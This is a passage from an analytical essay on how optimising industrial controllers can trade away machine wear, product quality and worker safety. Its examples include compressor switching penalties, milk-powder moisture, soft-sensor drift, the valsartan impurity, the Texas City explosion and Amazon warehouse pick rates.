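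The RL controller's apparent advantage disappeared on the real network. It cost slightly more than the incumbent and let the water get colder. Its runs averaged 10.8 hours and the incumbent's 11.2, but that gap is not meaningful, because three days have room for only six or seven such runs per unit and the heat stores started at different temperatures in the two tests. The difference between 4.4 hours in simulation and 10.8 in reality is more informative. The team had calibrated the simulator on factory data, and over two days its totals for electricity and gas were within about 6% of the measured ones. But it did not predict run length accurately, which depends on exactly when a temperature crosses a threshold. A simulator can evidently be good enough for predicting energy use and still be unreliable for predicting wear.

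### A free allowance of starts

Some manufacturers limit how often a machine may start within an hour, and a controller's designers can use that limit directly. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, did so for the compressed air supply of a tool factory, which has two variable-speed compressors and one that runs at a fixed speed. Their reward is:

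reward = −(electricity cost + pressure penalty + switching penalty)

The switching penalty applies only to the fixed-speed compressor. The compressor has an hourly allowance of switches that refills a little at every time step, and the controller is penalized only for exceeding it. The real limit is confidential, but suppose it is six starts an hour, so that the allowance refills by one start every ten minutes. A controller that starts the compressor every ten minutes makes 144 starts a day without penalty, while one that leaves its allowance unused and then makes seven starts in quick succession is penalized.

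An hourly limit on starts suits some kinds of damage better than others. Such limits typically protect a motor from overheating, since each start sends a surge of current through its windings, which then need time to cool. For overheating, five starts an hour may be nearly as safe as one. Worn bearings and seals don't recover between starts, so the 144th start of the day harms them as much as the first. A penalty for each start would count that harm, which an hourly limit doesn't, though a designer could easily use both.

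The pressure penalty grows as the pressure in the air tank rises above its reference value. The printed formula has no penalty for pressure too low for the factory's tools to work properly. Like Luo and colleagues' cooling reward, this reward is highest when everything is off, so something else has to keep the pressure up, presumably the permitted pressure range that the researchers built into the simulation.

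Bezold and colleagues trained the controller in simulation and tested it there against about two weeks of recorded demand from the factory. On a representative day, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller, which kept the air at a higher pressure than necessary. Compressing air to a higher pressure takes more energy. If anything, lower pressure is also easier on the equipment.

The effect on the compressors is less clear. The researchers plot how much air each one supplied during the day but don't report the number of starts under either controller. They say that changing the penalty weights mainly shifts the balance between energy, pressure and switching, so some other setting would presumably have led to less switching but a smaller saving. Without the counts, a factory manager can't tell whether the 4% saving required extra starts, or how many.

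PPO learned this task reliably, but SAC did not, even after some tuning. SAC worked for the heat pump, but that result doesn't show that it will be gentle on compressors in general.

### A simulated plant with a wear meter

The Industrial Benchmark, a simulated plant for testing RL, comes with a measure of wear already in the reward. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, built it from experience with industrial systems such as gas and wind turbines. It does not represent any real machine. A controller adjusts three settings between 0 and 100, called velocity (v), gain (g) and shift, and its reward is:

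reward = −consumption − 3 × fatigue

Leaving out noise, delays and the effect of shift, the two terms are:

consumption = exp((2p + 4v + 2.5g) ÷ 100)

fatigue = k × (30,000 ÷ (5v + 100) − 0.01g²), or zero if that is negative

Here p is an external load that the controller can't change, such as the demand on a power station or wind strength. The factor k lies between a third and 1 and tends to rise when the gain is kept low. Raising velocity or gain uses more energy but reduces fatigue, so the controller has to balance the two.

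Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward flawed because it "simply encourages inaction". The formulas don't support that. With a load of 70, they give:

| Velocity and gain | Consumption | 3 × fatigue | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 0 | 4 | 300 to 900 | 304 to 904 |
| Both at 50 | 105 | 61 to 182 | 165 to 287 |
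| Both at 100 | 2,697 | 0 | 2,697 |

Turning every setting down saves almost all the energy but still scores worse than the middle setting because of fatigue. Leaving the settings unchanged isn't optimal either, because Hein and colleagues designed the benchmark so that the best policy never settles at a fixed point.

Part of the disagreement may come from the factor of 3 on fatigue, which Gu and colleagues leave out when they write the reward as consumption plus fatigue. Without it, when fatigue is mild, the penalty would be 104 with both settings at 0 and 125 with both at 50, so turning both down would look slightly better. That advantage would not last, because low gain raises k, which increases fatigue.

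The larger difference is about the task. The benchmark calls the outside load a "setpoint", and Gu and colleagues treat it as one in the ordinary sense, a target that the velocity should reach. The original reward contains nothing for reaching it because matching the load was never the aim. For their version of the task they wrote a new reward:

reward = −[((setpoint − velocity) ÷ 10)² + 0.005 × consumption + 0.005 × fatigue]

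The objective now penalizes being 10 units away from the target as much as 200 units of fatigue. It also weights fatigue and consumption equally, whereas fatigue previously counted three times as much.

The best agent trained on this reward reduced the gain to its minimum. Gu and colleagues call this an "eco mode" that minimises all the costs. When they fixed gain and shift as this agent had and used an ordinary PID-type controller for the velocity, the total reward over a 200-step test improved from −292 to −203.

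Under the benchmark's formulas, low gain does not minimise fatigue. At a velocity and load of 70, cutting the gain from 50 to 0 lowers consumption from 233 to 67 but raises fatigue by at least 60%. The trade is probably still worthwhile, because the energy saved outweighs the added fatigue even at the original fatigue weight of 3. But someone who looked only at the total reward would conclude that the new settings were better for the machine and also used less energy.

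Results on this benchmark are also limited as evidence about wear, because Hein and colleagues assume that the controller can read the current fatigue at every step and that its designers know the correct reward. They add that in some of the industrial projects behind the benchmark, people had to adjust the reward before it properly expressed what they wanted. The benchmark is a fair test of whether an algorithm can balance energy against a wear reading, but in a real plant somebody has to produce that reading first.

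### Calculating the damage

Engineers were working on that problem in the 1990s, before deep RL. Asok Ray, Carl Lorenzo and others at Pennsylvania State University and NASA developed damage-mitigating, or life-extending, control. Ray and Dai (1995), in *Damage-Mitigating Control of a Reusable Rocket Engine for High Performance*, described the goal as high performance together with more durable structures. Because no meter measures wear directly, their method estimates it with a kind of soft sensor. A model takes quantities the plant measures, such as temperature and pressure, works out the stress at a critical point in the metal, and calculates the damage from that stress.

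Lorenzo, Ray and Holmes (2001), in *Nonlinear Control of a Reusable Rocket Engine for Life Extension*, give a formula for the fatigue damage to a turbine blade from one cycle of stress:

damage per cycle = 2 × (a ÷ (S − m))^11.7

The amplitude a is half the difference between the highest and lowest stress in the cycle, m is the average stress, and S is a constant for the blade's material, about 224,000 pounds per square inch (psi). The blade's life ends when the total damage reaches 1.

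The exponent makes damage very sensitive to stress amplitude. Raising the amplitude by 10% triples the damage, and lowering it by 10% removes about 70%. At an amplitude of 40,000 psi, reducing the average stress from 60,000 to 50,000 psi halves the damage. A few sharp peaks cause most of the damage, so a controller can sometimes extend a machine's life by trimming them, with little loss of performance.

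The controller for the rocket engine minimises a sum:

total cost = performance cost + damage cost

The performance cost measures how far the pressure in the combustion chamber and the mixture of oxygen and hydrogen stray from their targets. The damage cost includes the rate of damage and the accumulated damage in the blades of the engine's two turbines. Lorenzo and colleagues tuned the controller on a simulated manoeuvre lasting 0.6 seconds, in which the pressure rises by 11% in a tenth of a second and then holds steady. They built this controller as an outer layer around an ordinary performance controller, so that an operator could switch off the protection when performance mattered more, for instance in a military aircraft. Someone still has to choose the weight of each term, as in every other reward in this section, but here the weight applies to the damage itself rather than to a count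 of starts.

Kallappa and colleagues applied the approach to a simulated 525-megawatt power plant. They concentrated on the main steam header, a pipe with walls two inches thick that carries steam to the turbine, and modelled both the thinning of its wall and the growth of cracks. As well as including service life in the objective, they set two limits:

rate of damage at any moment ≤ a chosen maximum rate

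damage added by the whole manoeuvre ≤ a chosen total

Within these limits, the simulated plant could raise its output by 10% of full load per minute, going from half to full load in five minutes, and still meet its performance targets. This result is far more useful to a plant in Sim Gideon's position than advice to change load gently, because an operator could decide how much of the header's life each fast ramp may use and compare that with what the grid pays. Inspectors set operating limits for similar reasons, but usually as fixed temperatures and pressures that don't account for damage the part already has.

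Each part takes a lot of modelling. The header alone needed models of heat flow, elastic stress, permanent stretching and crack growth, and Kallappa and colleagues say a working system would have to cover all the plant's critical components. Until it does, a controller could reduce wear on the header by putting more stress on an unmodelled part, such as a pump.

The results also come from simulation, where the damage is whatever the model calculates. In a real plant, the steep formula would magnify any error. If the model puts the stress amplitude 5% too low, the calculated damage is only about 55% of the true figure. In the earlier example of a machine's speed and wear, an estimate that low made the outcome slightly worse than under the incumbent controller. The order of the loads also matters. One large stress can change how fast a crack grows under the smaller ones that follow, and a model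 that ignores this can get the lifetime badly wrong.

Lorenzo and colleagues argue that, for control, the absolute level of damage may matter less than getting the shape of the formula right. One reason is that inspections can correct the level more easily. If the model always puts the stress amplitude 5% too low, it understates all fatigue damage by the same factor, so engineers who find nearly twice the predicted damage at the first inspection can nearly double the damage term. Correcting the shape takes more inspections, after periods in which the plant has run in different ways. If engineers can examine the header only once a year, they may need several years of data, and a controller that has settled into one way of running the plant will provide very little variety.

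## What happens to product quality that is measured late or only in part?

Product quality is easier to measure than wear because a technician can test a sample in a laboratory. But the plant keeps producing while the result is pending, and the laboratory tests only certain properties. A controller that optimises yield or energy can therefore make the product worse between tests, or in ways the tests don't cover.

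### A limit, a laboratory and an estimate

A plant needs laboratory results to check a specification limit, such as at most 0.5% impurity, and these results often come hours apart. Many plants use a soft sensor to estimate the impurity between results. The controller keeps the estimate within the limit, and engineers use the laboratory results to check and correct the soft sensor.

The form of a quality limit affects what an optimiser will do. Bloor and colleagues write quality limits as probabilities, such as a 99% chance that the product is within its limits at each step. They note that RL methods for constrained problems typically enforce a limit only on average, which is not enough for most engineering systems. A limit of 0.5% average impurity would let a plant make half its batches at 0.2% and half at 0.8%.

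A reward based on average quality can fail to penalize a substandard product. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers, 2025) describes a simulated recycling plant that sorts waste into five containers. The sorting controller's reward depends on the average gap between the containers' purity and their required thresholds. If four containers are 2 percentage points purer than required and the fifth is 8 points below, the average gap is zero. The controller then gets the same reward as if all five had exactly met their thresholds, although a buyer could reject the fifth.

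### Selling more water

A spray dryer turns concentrated milk into powder with hot air, and the powder must stay below a moisture limit. *Economic Model Predictive Control for Spray Drying Plants* (Petersen, 2016) reports trials on a full-size dryer making about 7.5 tonnes an hour. The existing controller held only the exhaust air temperature steady, and operators had to manage the moisture. The new system used model predictive control (MPC), with a real-time optimisation layer that ran every five minutes.

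The milk powder's average moisture rose from 2.633% under the incumbent to 2.746% in one trial and 2.799% in another. Petersen values the extra moisture at about €186,000 a year and the energy saving at about €6,900, so the moisture accounts for 96% of the benefit. At his price of €2.50 a kilogram, the extra moisture would be about 74 tonnes of water a year, sold as powder.

This is real income for the owner, but customers who pay by weight would get 74 tonnes less milk solids for the same money. By contrast, Evonik's column saved steam while its product stayed within specification.

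The extra water may also affect how well the powder keeps. *Humidity-driven lactose crystallization on milk powders* explains that water lowers the temperature at which the powder's milk sugar and protein turn from glassy to rubbery. If that temperature falls below the storage temperature, particles stick together and the powder cakes. *Integrated Analytical Approach to Identify Whey Permeate Powder Caking* notes that, past a certain point, a little more moisture can disproportionately raise water activity, a measure of how much of the water is unbound. Water activity usually predicts a dairy powder's storage life better than moisture does.

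An increase of 0.17 percentage points may well be harmless in Petersen's powder, but his trial results don't include storage tests. The controller also applied its limits to estimated values, and the measured values sometimes crossed them, particularly during large disturbances. Petersen considers these crossings acceptable because the limits already include a margin.

### Limits and loss functions

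If the limit is 3%, a pass/fail test treats powder with 2.99% moisture as perfect and powder with 3.01% as a failure. The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi argued that losses begin as soon as a product departs from its target. Lofthouse (1999), in *The Taguchi loss function*, quotes his definition of quality as "the loss imparted to society from the time the product is shipped". Cannella (2001), summarising an article by Taguchi and Don Clausing, gives the formula:

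loss = C × (distance from target)²

C converts the squared distance into money. The average loss over many products is C times the sum of the variance (the spread squared) and the squared distance between the products' average value and the target.

Suppose the target is 2.5% moisture, the limit is 3%, and a tonne of powder at the limit costs customers €25 in caking and wasted time. C is then €25 ÷ 0.5², or 100. Each extra 0.1 percentage points of moisture adds about 1 kg of water to a tonne, and that water sells for €2.50.

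| Operation | Average moisture (%) | Spread (points) | Extra water sold (€/tonne) | Quality loss (€/tonne) | Net (€/tonne) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent controller | 2.50 | 0.15 | 0 | 2.25 | −2.25 |
| New controller, same average | 2.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| New controller, best average | 2.62 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.69 | +1.31 |
| New controller, close to the limit | 2.85 | 0.05 | 8.75 | 12.50 | −3.75 |

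If moisture is normally distributed, more than 99.8% of the powder passes in every row. A controller rewarded for yield within the limit chooses the last row, and the accounts show a gain of €8.75 a tonne. With customers' losses included, the result is €1.50 a tonne worse than under the incumbent. Steadier control alone was worth €2 a tonne, but the controller used it to raise yield by moving the average moisture closer to the limit.

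The answer depends on the €25 a tonne that powder at the limit costs customers, a figure few plants would know. If the cost were below about €21 a tonne, running at the limit would beat the incumbent. As with wear, a rough figure would still help. If the loss were priced at half its true cost, the controller would aim for 2.75% moisture and do €2 a tonne better than the incumbent.

Common quality statistics can miss this problem. The process capability index, Cpk, is the distance from the average to the nearest limit, divided by three times the spread. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) uses Cpk to judge a controller's effect on product moisture and calls it a "gold standard" for assessing quality consistency. In the example, Cpk is 1.11 for the incumbent and only slightly lower, at 1.00, close to the limit, even though the loss is much larger there. If there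 were limits on both sides of the target, Cpk would fall as the average moved away from the middle, but with only an upper limit, Cpk does not depend on the target.

Evidence for Taguchi's view includes a comparison of Sony televisions made in Japan and the United States. According to Accendo Reliability, sets near the tolerance limits tended to disappoint customers even though they met the specification, but that account gives no figures. A squared loss also won't suit every product. For example, an impurity that is harmless up to a threshold and dangerous above it needs a hard limit.

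### When the controller moves the plant away from the data

The instrument on Petersen's dryer updated its moisture reading every three or four minutes. If a plant relies on a soft sensor to estimate quality between laboratory samples, the controller can invalidate the estimate by changing how the plant runs.

Suppose impurity depends on how dirty the feed is and on how much steam the plant uses, in tonnes an hour:

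impurity (%) = 0.3 + 0.2 × dirt − 0.1 × (steam − 10)

Operators have always added steam when the feed was dirty, following the rule steam = 10 + dirt. This was never quite enough to compensate, so the plant's records fit a different formula perfectly:

impurity (%) = 0.3 + 0.1 × (steam − 10)

A soft sensor fitted to these records estimates higher impurity when steam use is higher. With clean feed, a controller that cuts steam from 10 tonnes to 7 lowers the estimated impurity from 0.3% to zero, while the true impurity rises to 0.6%. The controller appears to have saved energy and improved quality. The review *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025) notes more generally that soft sensors reflect associations in their training data, which may differ from the relationships that determine quality. Engineers could expose this error by changing the steam slightly and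 testing the product, much as Luo and colleagues tested their cooling model with small setpoint changes.

A very accurate estimator can fail once a controller acts on its estimates. *Offline accuracy is not enough* (Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli, 2026) simulates a controller that reduces friction in turbulent flow by blowing and sucking fluid through a wall. The controller needs the flow's velocity just above the wall, where placing a sensor is impractical, so a neural network estimated the velocity from friction at the wall. On held-out data, the correlation between estimated and true velocity was 0.99. When the estimates drove the controller, the correlation fell below 0.5 within about five control updates and reached zero within 15 to 20.

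Small errors in the finest details of the flow caused the failure. They hardly affected the accuracy score, but the controller turned them into real disturbances in the flow. These disturbances changed the wall friction and gave the network inputs unlike its training data. Smoothing the estimates delayed the simulation's breakdown but made the estimates drift away from the true flow sooner.

The researchers stabilised the system by removing the finest details from the control action and retraining the network on data from its own operation. After one round of retraining, the controller reduced drag by 21.0%, compared with 22.7% when it used the true velocity. A chemical plant changes far more slowly than turbulence, so its soft sensor would probably fail more slowly too. But the simulation supplied the true velocity at every update for retraining, whereas a plant would have to wait for laboratory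 measurements.

*Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) lists a change of control policy among the causes of soft-sensor drift, along with new feedstock, maintenance and drifting instruments. Correcting the drift through new samples, laboratory work and retraining can take hours or days, and the biased estimates still affect control and alarms in the meantime. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) finds that quality predictions for a material used to make semiconductors deteriorated rapidly without regular retraining, and suggests retraining about every five batches.

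An estimate can have a small average error and still not be useful. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) estimated the composition of sinter, the baked iron ore that goes into blast furnaces, with a model designed to adapt to drift. The model's estimates of total iron were typically within 0.32% of the true value. But the iron content varied so little that using its average over the test period as every estimate would have given smaller squared errors. The model did much better on silica, explaining about two-thirds of the variation.

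Retraining is a problem for medicine factories, which have to show that a model works before using it. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, draft guidance from an international group of medicines inspectorates, says that models that keep learning during use should not perform critical tasks. The factory must consider whether to retest the model after any change to the process, and must monitor whether inputs stay within the range the model was designed for. Switching to an optimising controller would be such a change. A factory could retrain a model and freeze it again every five batches, but it would have to evaluate each new version. GMP Publishing reported in 2026 that the European Medicines Agency was reassessing the draft's exclusion of adaptive models.

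### Lost product, energy and movement in one formula

A controller can also include poor quality in its objective as a cost. Valábek, Horváthová and Klaučo (2025), in *Deep Koopman Economic Model Predictive Control of a Pasteurisation Unit*, did this for a laboratory-scale pasteuriser, which heats a liquid to kill microbes. Product that stays too cool has to be thrown away. They compared two MPC controllers with the same cost function, one using a conventional plant model and the other a model learned by neural networks. The costs below cover four simulated hours, including a cold start and a pump failure:

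| Cost term | Weight relative to electricity | Conventional model (cents) | Learned model (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1 | 4.564 | 4.106 |
| Discarded product | 105 | 2.740 | 0.799 |
| Feed flow outside its preferred range | 10 | 0.298 | 0.151 |
| Temperature inside the safety margin | 1.3 | 0.100 | 0.036 |
| Pump and heater movement (squared) | 100 | 0.504 | 0.451 |
| Total | | 8.207 | 5.542 |

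The weights multiply quantities in different units, so a weight of 105 doesn't mean that product is worth 105 times as much as electricity. Nearly three-quarters of the saving came from discarding less product, so in this case the economic objective and quality improved together.

The discard cost is an approximation. Liquid that is 0.1°C too cool has to be thrown away, just like liquid that is 1°C too cool, but the formula assigns it a tenth of the cost. Valábek and colleagues chose this version because the exact one would be much harder to optimise.

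The two product temperatures have lower limits of 72.5°C and 73°C and an upper limit of 100°C. Between those limits, the formula has no direct penalty for overheating, which can spoil the taste and leave deposits on the equipment. The electricity term partly makes up for this, because further heating costs more.

The formula does not protect holding time in the same way, although pasteurisation depends on how long the liquid stays hot as well as on its temperature. The preferred feed flow is 5.8 to 7.4 cubic centimetres a second, but the controller may raise it to 11.9, which roughly halves the time the liquid spends in the holding tube compared with a flow of 5.8. The formula penalises flows outside the preferred range but never calculates holding time. It also includes no revenue for output, so the controller has little incentive to raise the flow. Adding revenue for each litre produced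 would create that incentive. Neither version would account for microbes that enter the product after heating.

### An impurity outside the specification

The drug industry has a well-documented case of an unmeasured quality problem, though people rather than a controller did the optimising. In November 2011 the Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai approved a new process for making valsartan, a blood pressure drug. The change, which included a different solvent, was meant to raise yield and cut costs. The new process created a cancer-causing impurity called NDMA, and *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018), a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration, says that the company failed to assess adequately whether the process could create such impurities.

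The company's own test charts from 2012 batches showed an unidentified peak where NDMA would be expected to appear. The company told inspectors that it had dismissed a peak in that region as noise. NDMA was discovered only after a customer complained in June 2018 about an unknown peak, more than six years after the change.

Some recalled tablets contained up to 20.19 micrograms of NDMA, according to FDA's *Laboratory analysis of valsartan products*. That is 210 times the daily amount the agency considers reasonably safe over a lifetime. The agency estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose every day for four years, there might be one additional case of cancer among them. It later stressed that the actual risk was probably much lower.

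FDA also found NDMA in batches from a process that didn't use the new solvent, so the solvent doesn't fully explain the contamination. A controller that adjusts a few setpoints couldn't have introduced a solvent, but reaction temperature, reaction time and solvent reuse can also affect which impurities form. A reward for yield doesn't penalize an impurity that nobody tests for.

### When customers find the problem

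Defenders of measurable objectives can reply that quality is eventually measured in the market, since customers test what they buy, return bad batches and change suppliers, and auditors inspect the plant. A customer exposed the valsartan problem, and FDAnews' *Chinese API Maker That Sparked Valsartan Recall Gets a Close-Out* (2021) reports that FDA closed its warning letter after the company took corrective action.

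Plants also often run close to a limit deliberately. Rockwell Automation's *Miraka benefits from model predictive control solution* describes "targeting an increased powder moisture" as one way its controller raised a dairy's yield. If buyers have agreed to a moisture limit and a price, a seller who goes right up to the limit is still keeping the agreement. Other plants prefer to aim for a target moisture. Food Engineering's *Smart software helps whey and milk powder production* quotes a manager at the dairy company Valio, who says that wet powder gets sticky while overly dry powder makes dust and wastes energy. Both problems cost the plant money, so it has its own reasons to stay near the target.

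These corrections work best when the problem appears before the product leaves the plant. If a laboratory takes four hours to find a fault, a dryer like Petersen's will have made about 30 tonnes of bad powder, which the plant can hold back. If the first complaint about caking arrives after three months, the dryer will have made about 13,500 tonnes, and customers may have used much of it. Some harms would never produce a complaint. Patients could not have noticed one extra cancer among 8,000 people, many of whom would develop cancer anyway.

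A plant can shorten the delay by checking its product for any change, including changes in properties that have no set limit. FDA asked Zhejiang Huahai for procedures to compare the impurities in its products with past records at regular intervals, to catch the effects of new materials, operating settings or processes. A plant that did this soon after installing a new controller might notice an unfamiliar peak within days, if its instruments could detect the impurity and someone investigated the peak.

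## Can worker safety be part of a measured objective?

A controller that sets the speed of a packing line also sets the pace for the people beside it, and one that runs a reactor closer to its limits changes the risk to everyone on site. Employers already count injuries, unlike wear or drifting quality, so a plant could in principle subtract a penalty for each one from its controller's reward, but injuries are too rare to guide a controller that acts every few minutes, and major accidents are rarer still.

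### Too few injuries to learn from

American companies usually measure safety by the total recordable incident rate (TRIR):

TRIR = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

An injury is recordable if it causes death, needs medical treatment beyond first aid, or leads to time off, restricted work or a transfer to another job. The injury rate is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, so a rate of 1 means roughly one injury a year for every 100 full-time employees. All recordable injuries count equally, so a cut that needs four stitches raises the rate as much as a death does.

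A site with 500 people works about a million hours a year. At a rate of one recordable injury per 200,000 hours, it has five a year, and a controller that acts every five minutes makes about 21,000 decisions for each injury. Nobody could tell which of those decisions, if any, contributed to the injury.

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, studied 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They report a total of 3.26 trillion worker-hours, but that would take about 109 million people working full-time for all 15 years, so the true figure is probably in the billions. They fitted a statistical model to each company's record and tested how well it predicted the injury rate. Between 96% and 98% of the variation was random, and past rates predicted future rates reasonably well only with at least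 100 months of data. The rate had no detectable association with deaths, but deaths are so rare that a real link could be hard to find.

Suppose a new controller doubles the injury rate at the 500-person site. The managers know the old rate exactly, accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real increase. If injuries follow the standard statistical pattern for rare, independent events, the wait is:

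| Change in TRIR | Injuries a year | Time needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | From 5 to 10 | About 2 years |
| From 3 to 6 | From 15 to 30 | About 8 months |
| From 1 to 1.2 | From 5 to 6 | About 33 years |

In practice, the managers would have to estimate the old rate from the site's records, so detecting the doubling from 1 to 2 would take nearly four years of data before the change and nearly four after it.

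A larger company that installed the same controller at 100 such sites on the same day could detect a doubling in about a week. But many plants are one of a kind, and even a quick result would apply only to the controller as a whole, without showing which setpoints it should avoid.

Pooling data helps little with the worst accidents. If a change raised a plant's annual chance of a fatal explosion from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the plant would still have a 96% chance of running for 40 years without one.

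### A good injury rate at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The board says all 15 died in or near trailers, some of which stood as close as 121 feet to a drum that vented flammable liquid and vapour straight into the air.

At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to review safety at its five US refineries. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases (quoted in Izundu, *Oil & Gas Journal*, January 2007). The board similarly found that most attention went to the injury rate while the management of process safety had "serious deficiencies"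 (quoted in ICIS, *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety*, 2007).

The two kinds of safety require different precautions. Gloves and handrails prevent cuts and falls, which make up much of an injury count, but they don't stop a vessel from releasing flammable liquid. Parking a trailer near a vent adds nothing to the injury rate until something ignites.

At Texas City, people in more than one organisation did the optimising, rather than an algorithm. According to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007), the board criticised OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, for concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which left less attention for catastrophic hazards. The company and its regulator therefore both relied on injury rates as a proxy for safety, so neither was well placed to notice that the proxy had failed.

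The investigators disagreed about motive. The Chemical Safety Board blamed cost-cutting and pressure to produce. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reports that the Baker panel found no evidence that BP had intentionally skimped on safety to save money. Motive matters for judging BP, but less for designing an objective, because a manager can cut a maintenance budget in good faith if the only safety figure on the monthly report keeps improving. A controller whose objective contained costs and the injury rate would likewise have been rewarded for continuing to cut.

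### The pace of warehouse work

The figures people watched at Texas City omitted the dangerous quantity. In a warehouse, the measured quantity, output per hour, can itself be the source of harm because it depends on how fast people move.

Amazon measures a warehouse worker's productivity as tasks completed per hour. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describes how scanners track each worker's activity and workstation screens constantly display the result. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, robots bring tall containers to "pickers", who take out the items customers ordered. The gap between containers is much like a setpoint, because software can change it and it affects how quickly the picker has to work.

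In December 2024, the Democratic staff of the US Senate HELP Committee published an investigation of these warehouses, *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*. It draws on 135 interviews and internal Amazon documents, though Amazon supplied only some of the documents the committee asked for.

According to the documents, Amazon began a study called Project Soteria in 2020 to find out why its injury rates had fallen by 40% early in the pandemic. The team analysed 42 variables for about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks, a scale at which injuries are common enough to study. It linked injuries to the number of items a worker handled per hour. It also attributed part of the fall to Amazon temporarily pausing automatic disciplinary warnings for its slowest workers and allowing more time off. The team asked to keep the pause and to test more flexible time off. Senior managers refused and asked for ways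 to reduce injuries without slowing the work or delaying deliveries.

The team then looked for policies that would "maximize rates/productivity" while keeping the likelihood of injury below a threshold, which is how an engineer would write the problem for an optimiser. For pickers in robotic warehouses, the solution was to raise the rate from 282 items an hour to 341 without increasing injuries. This plan depended on full staffing, a more than sixfold increase in unpaid time off, and other changes. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted it.

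As with the moisture limit on milk powder, the optimiser turns the whole benefit of more rest and more staff into speed, so the workers end up no safer.

In 2022 another Amazon team, Core AI, reviewed Soteria's later work and disputed the link between speed and injury. In Core AI's data, faster workers had fewer injuries, and the team suggested that slower workers might be more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". But Core AI could not follow individuals over time, so a worker who slowed down because of a sore shoulder and then reported it would be counted as a slow worker who got hurt. It also had no data on how fast each person was expected to work. Soteria's early findings have a weakness too, since much besides discipline changed in March 2020, and an Amazon economist later testified that Soteria had failed to control for confounding factors.

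An experiment would have given better evidence than either analysis. Soteria had proposed a pilot that would add 10 to 15 seconds before each new container arrived. Amazon could have run it at randomly chosen sites and compared injuries there with injuries at other sites. Core AI recommended against the pilot, and Amazon did not run it.

A separate study, Project Elderwand, used strain on the lower back to estimate a physical limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift. The average was 2,398. The project estimated that enforcing the limit would reduce the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1%, but the number of picks would fall by exactly the same percentage, so the estimate seems to assume that risk is proportional to picks. The project also estimated that every extra 100 items picked raises the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%, which would make the benefit of the limit only about 3% to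 4%. Either figure could be right, and the case for the limit is much weaker if the lower one is.

Amazon tested software that imposed breaks to enforce the limit, and by the project's own account the test was too small to show an effect on injuries. The company says the test showed that the intervention was ineffective. But its witness in a Washington state case explained that the software could not enforce the limit, so the test provides little evidence about whether slower picking protects people's backs.

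### Amazon's reply and later findings

In its published response, Amazon calls Soteria analytically unsound and says the company never used it. Its main argument is that deliveries became faster between 2019 and 2023 while its US recordable injury rate fell 28% and its lost-time injury rate fell 75%. It attributes the faster deliveries to storing products closer to customers. That is a fair objection to treating delivery speed as a measure of strain, but it also means that faster deliveries combined with fewer injuries can't show that faster picking is safe.

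The committee and Amazon also compare Amazon's warehouses with different employers. The committee calculates that the warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon says its large warehouses average 1,400 employees each, so it compares them with employers of more than 1,000 people.

Amazon has so far won the main court case about work pace. Washington's labour department had cited three Amazon facilities for repetitive work at a dangerous speed. A judge dismissed all four citations in July 2024, finding that the state had not persuasively linked the injuries to specific jobs. Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports that an appeals board let the ruling stand that October. The state planned to appeal again.

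In December 2024, the US Department of Labor announced a settlement under which Amazon would pay $145,000 and assess ergonomic risks across its facilities over two years. The measures the department lists include adjustable workstations and job rotation but no cap on the picking rate. According to Irizarry Aponte's *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse*, New York began investigating in November 2026 whether the warehouse had broken a state law on disclosing quotas. Amazon says it complies with the law and has no fixed quotas.

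The best independent evidence comes from *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023), which compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its conventional ones. The robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries (those that kept people off work) but 77% more non-severe ones, such as strains that led to lighter duties. The researchers attribute at least part of the increase to the faster pace of work. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) notes that the study used records from 2016 to 2019, so it doesn't describe Amazon's current network, and that it can't prove any particular robot caused an injury.

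These results show how much depends on the choice of count. Suppose a conventional warehouse has 20 severe and 30 non-severe injuries a year. Applying the study's percentages gives 12 severe and 53 non-severe injuries at a robotic one:

| Measure | Conventional | Robotic |
|---|---|---|
| Severe injuries | 20 | 12 |
| All injuries | 50 | 65 |
| All injuries, with a severe one counted as five | 130 | 113 |

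A company would conclude that the robots made work much safer if it counted only lost-time injuries, but less safe if it counted every recordable injury equally. In this example, the robotic warehouse scores better on safety only if a severe injury has at least about three times the weight of a non-severe one.

### What else could a plant count?

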